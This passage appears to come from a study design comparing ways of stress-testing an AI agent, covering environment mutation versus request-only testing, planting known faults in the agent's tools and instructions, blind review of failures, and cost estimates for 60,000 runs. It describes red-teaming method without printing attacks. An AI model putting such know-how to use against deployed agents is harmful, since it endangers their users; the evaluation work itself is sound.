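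The budget should include the work of writing mutants, building environments and rerunning tests. Otherwise the preparation for environment mutation goes uncounted. Reviewers should confirm failures without knowing which version found them, because an altered environment often changes the right answer and may cause more false alarms. They should also group failures by cause. If they label failures by the mutation that exposed them, the request-only and environment-only versions will never be counted as finding the same failure.

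Planting some known faults in the agent's tools and instructions would help the researchers see which ones each version missed. The rest of the comparison should use the agent as its developers released it, since planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

Running ten campaigns of 1,000 runs on each of the six versions would take 60,000 runs. At ABTest's average price, they would cost about $39,000, excluding the cost of reviewing the results. On a small open model at AutoPI's speed, they would cost less than $40, but the result might not hold for stronger agents.
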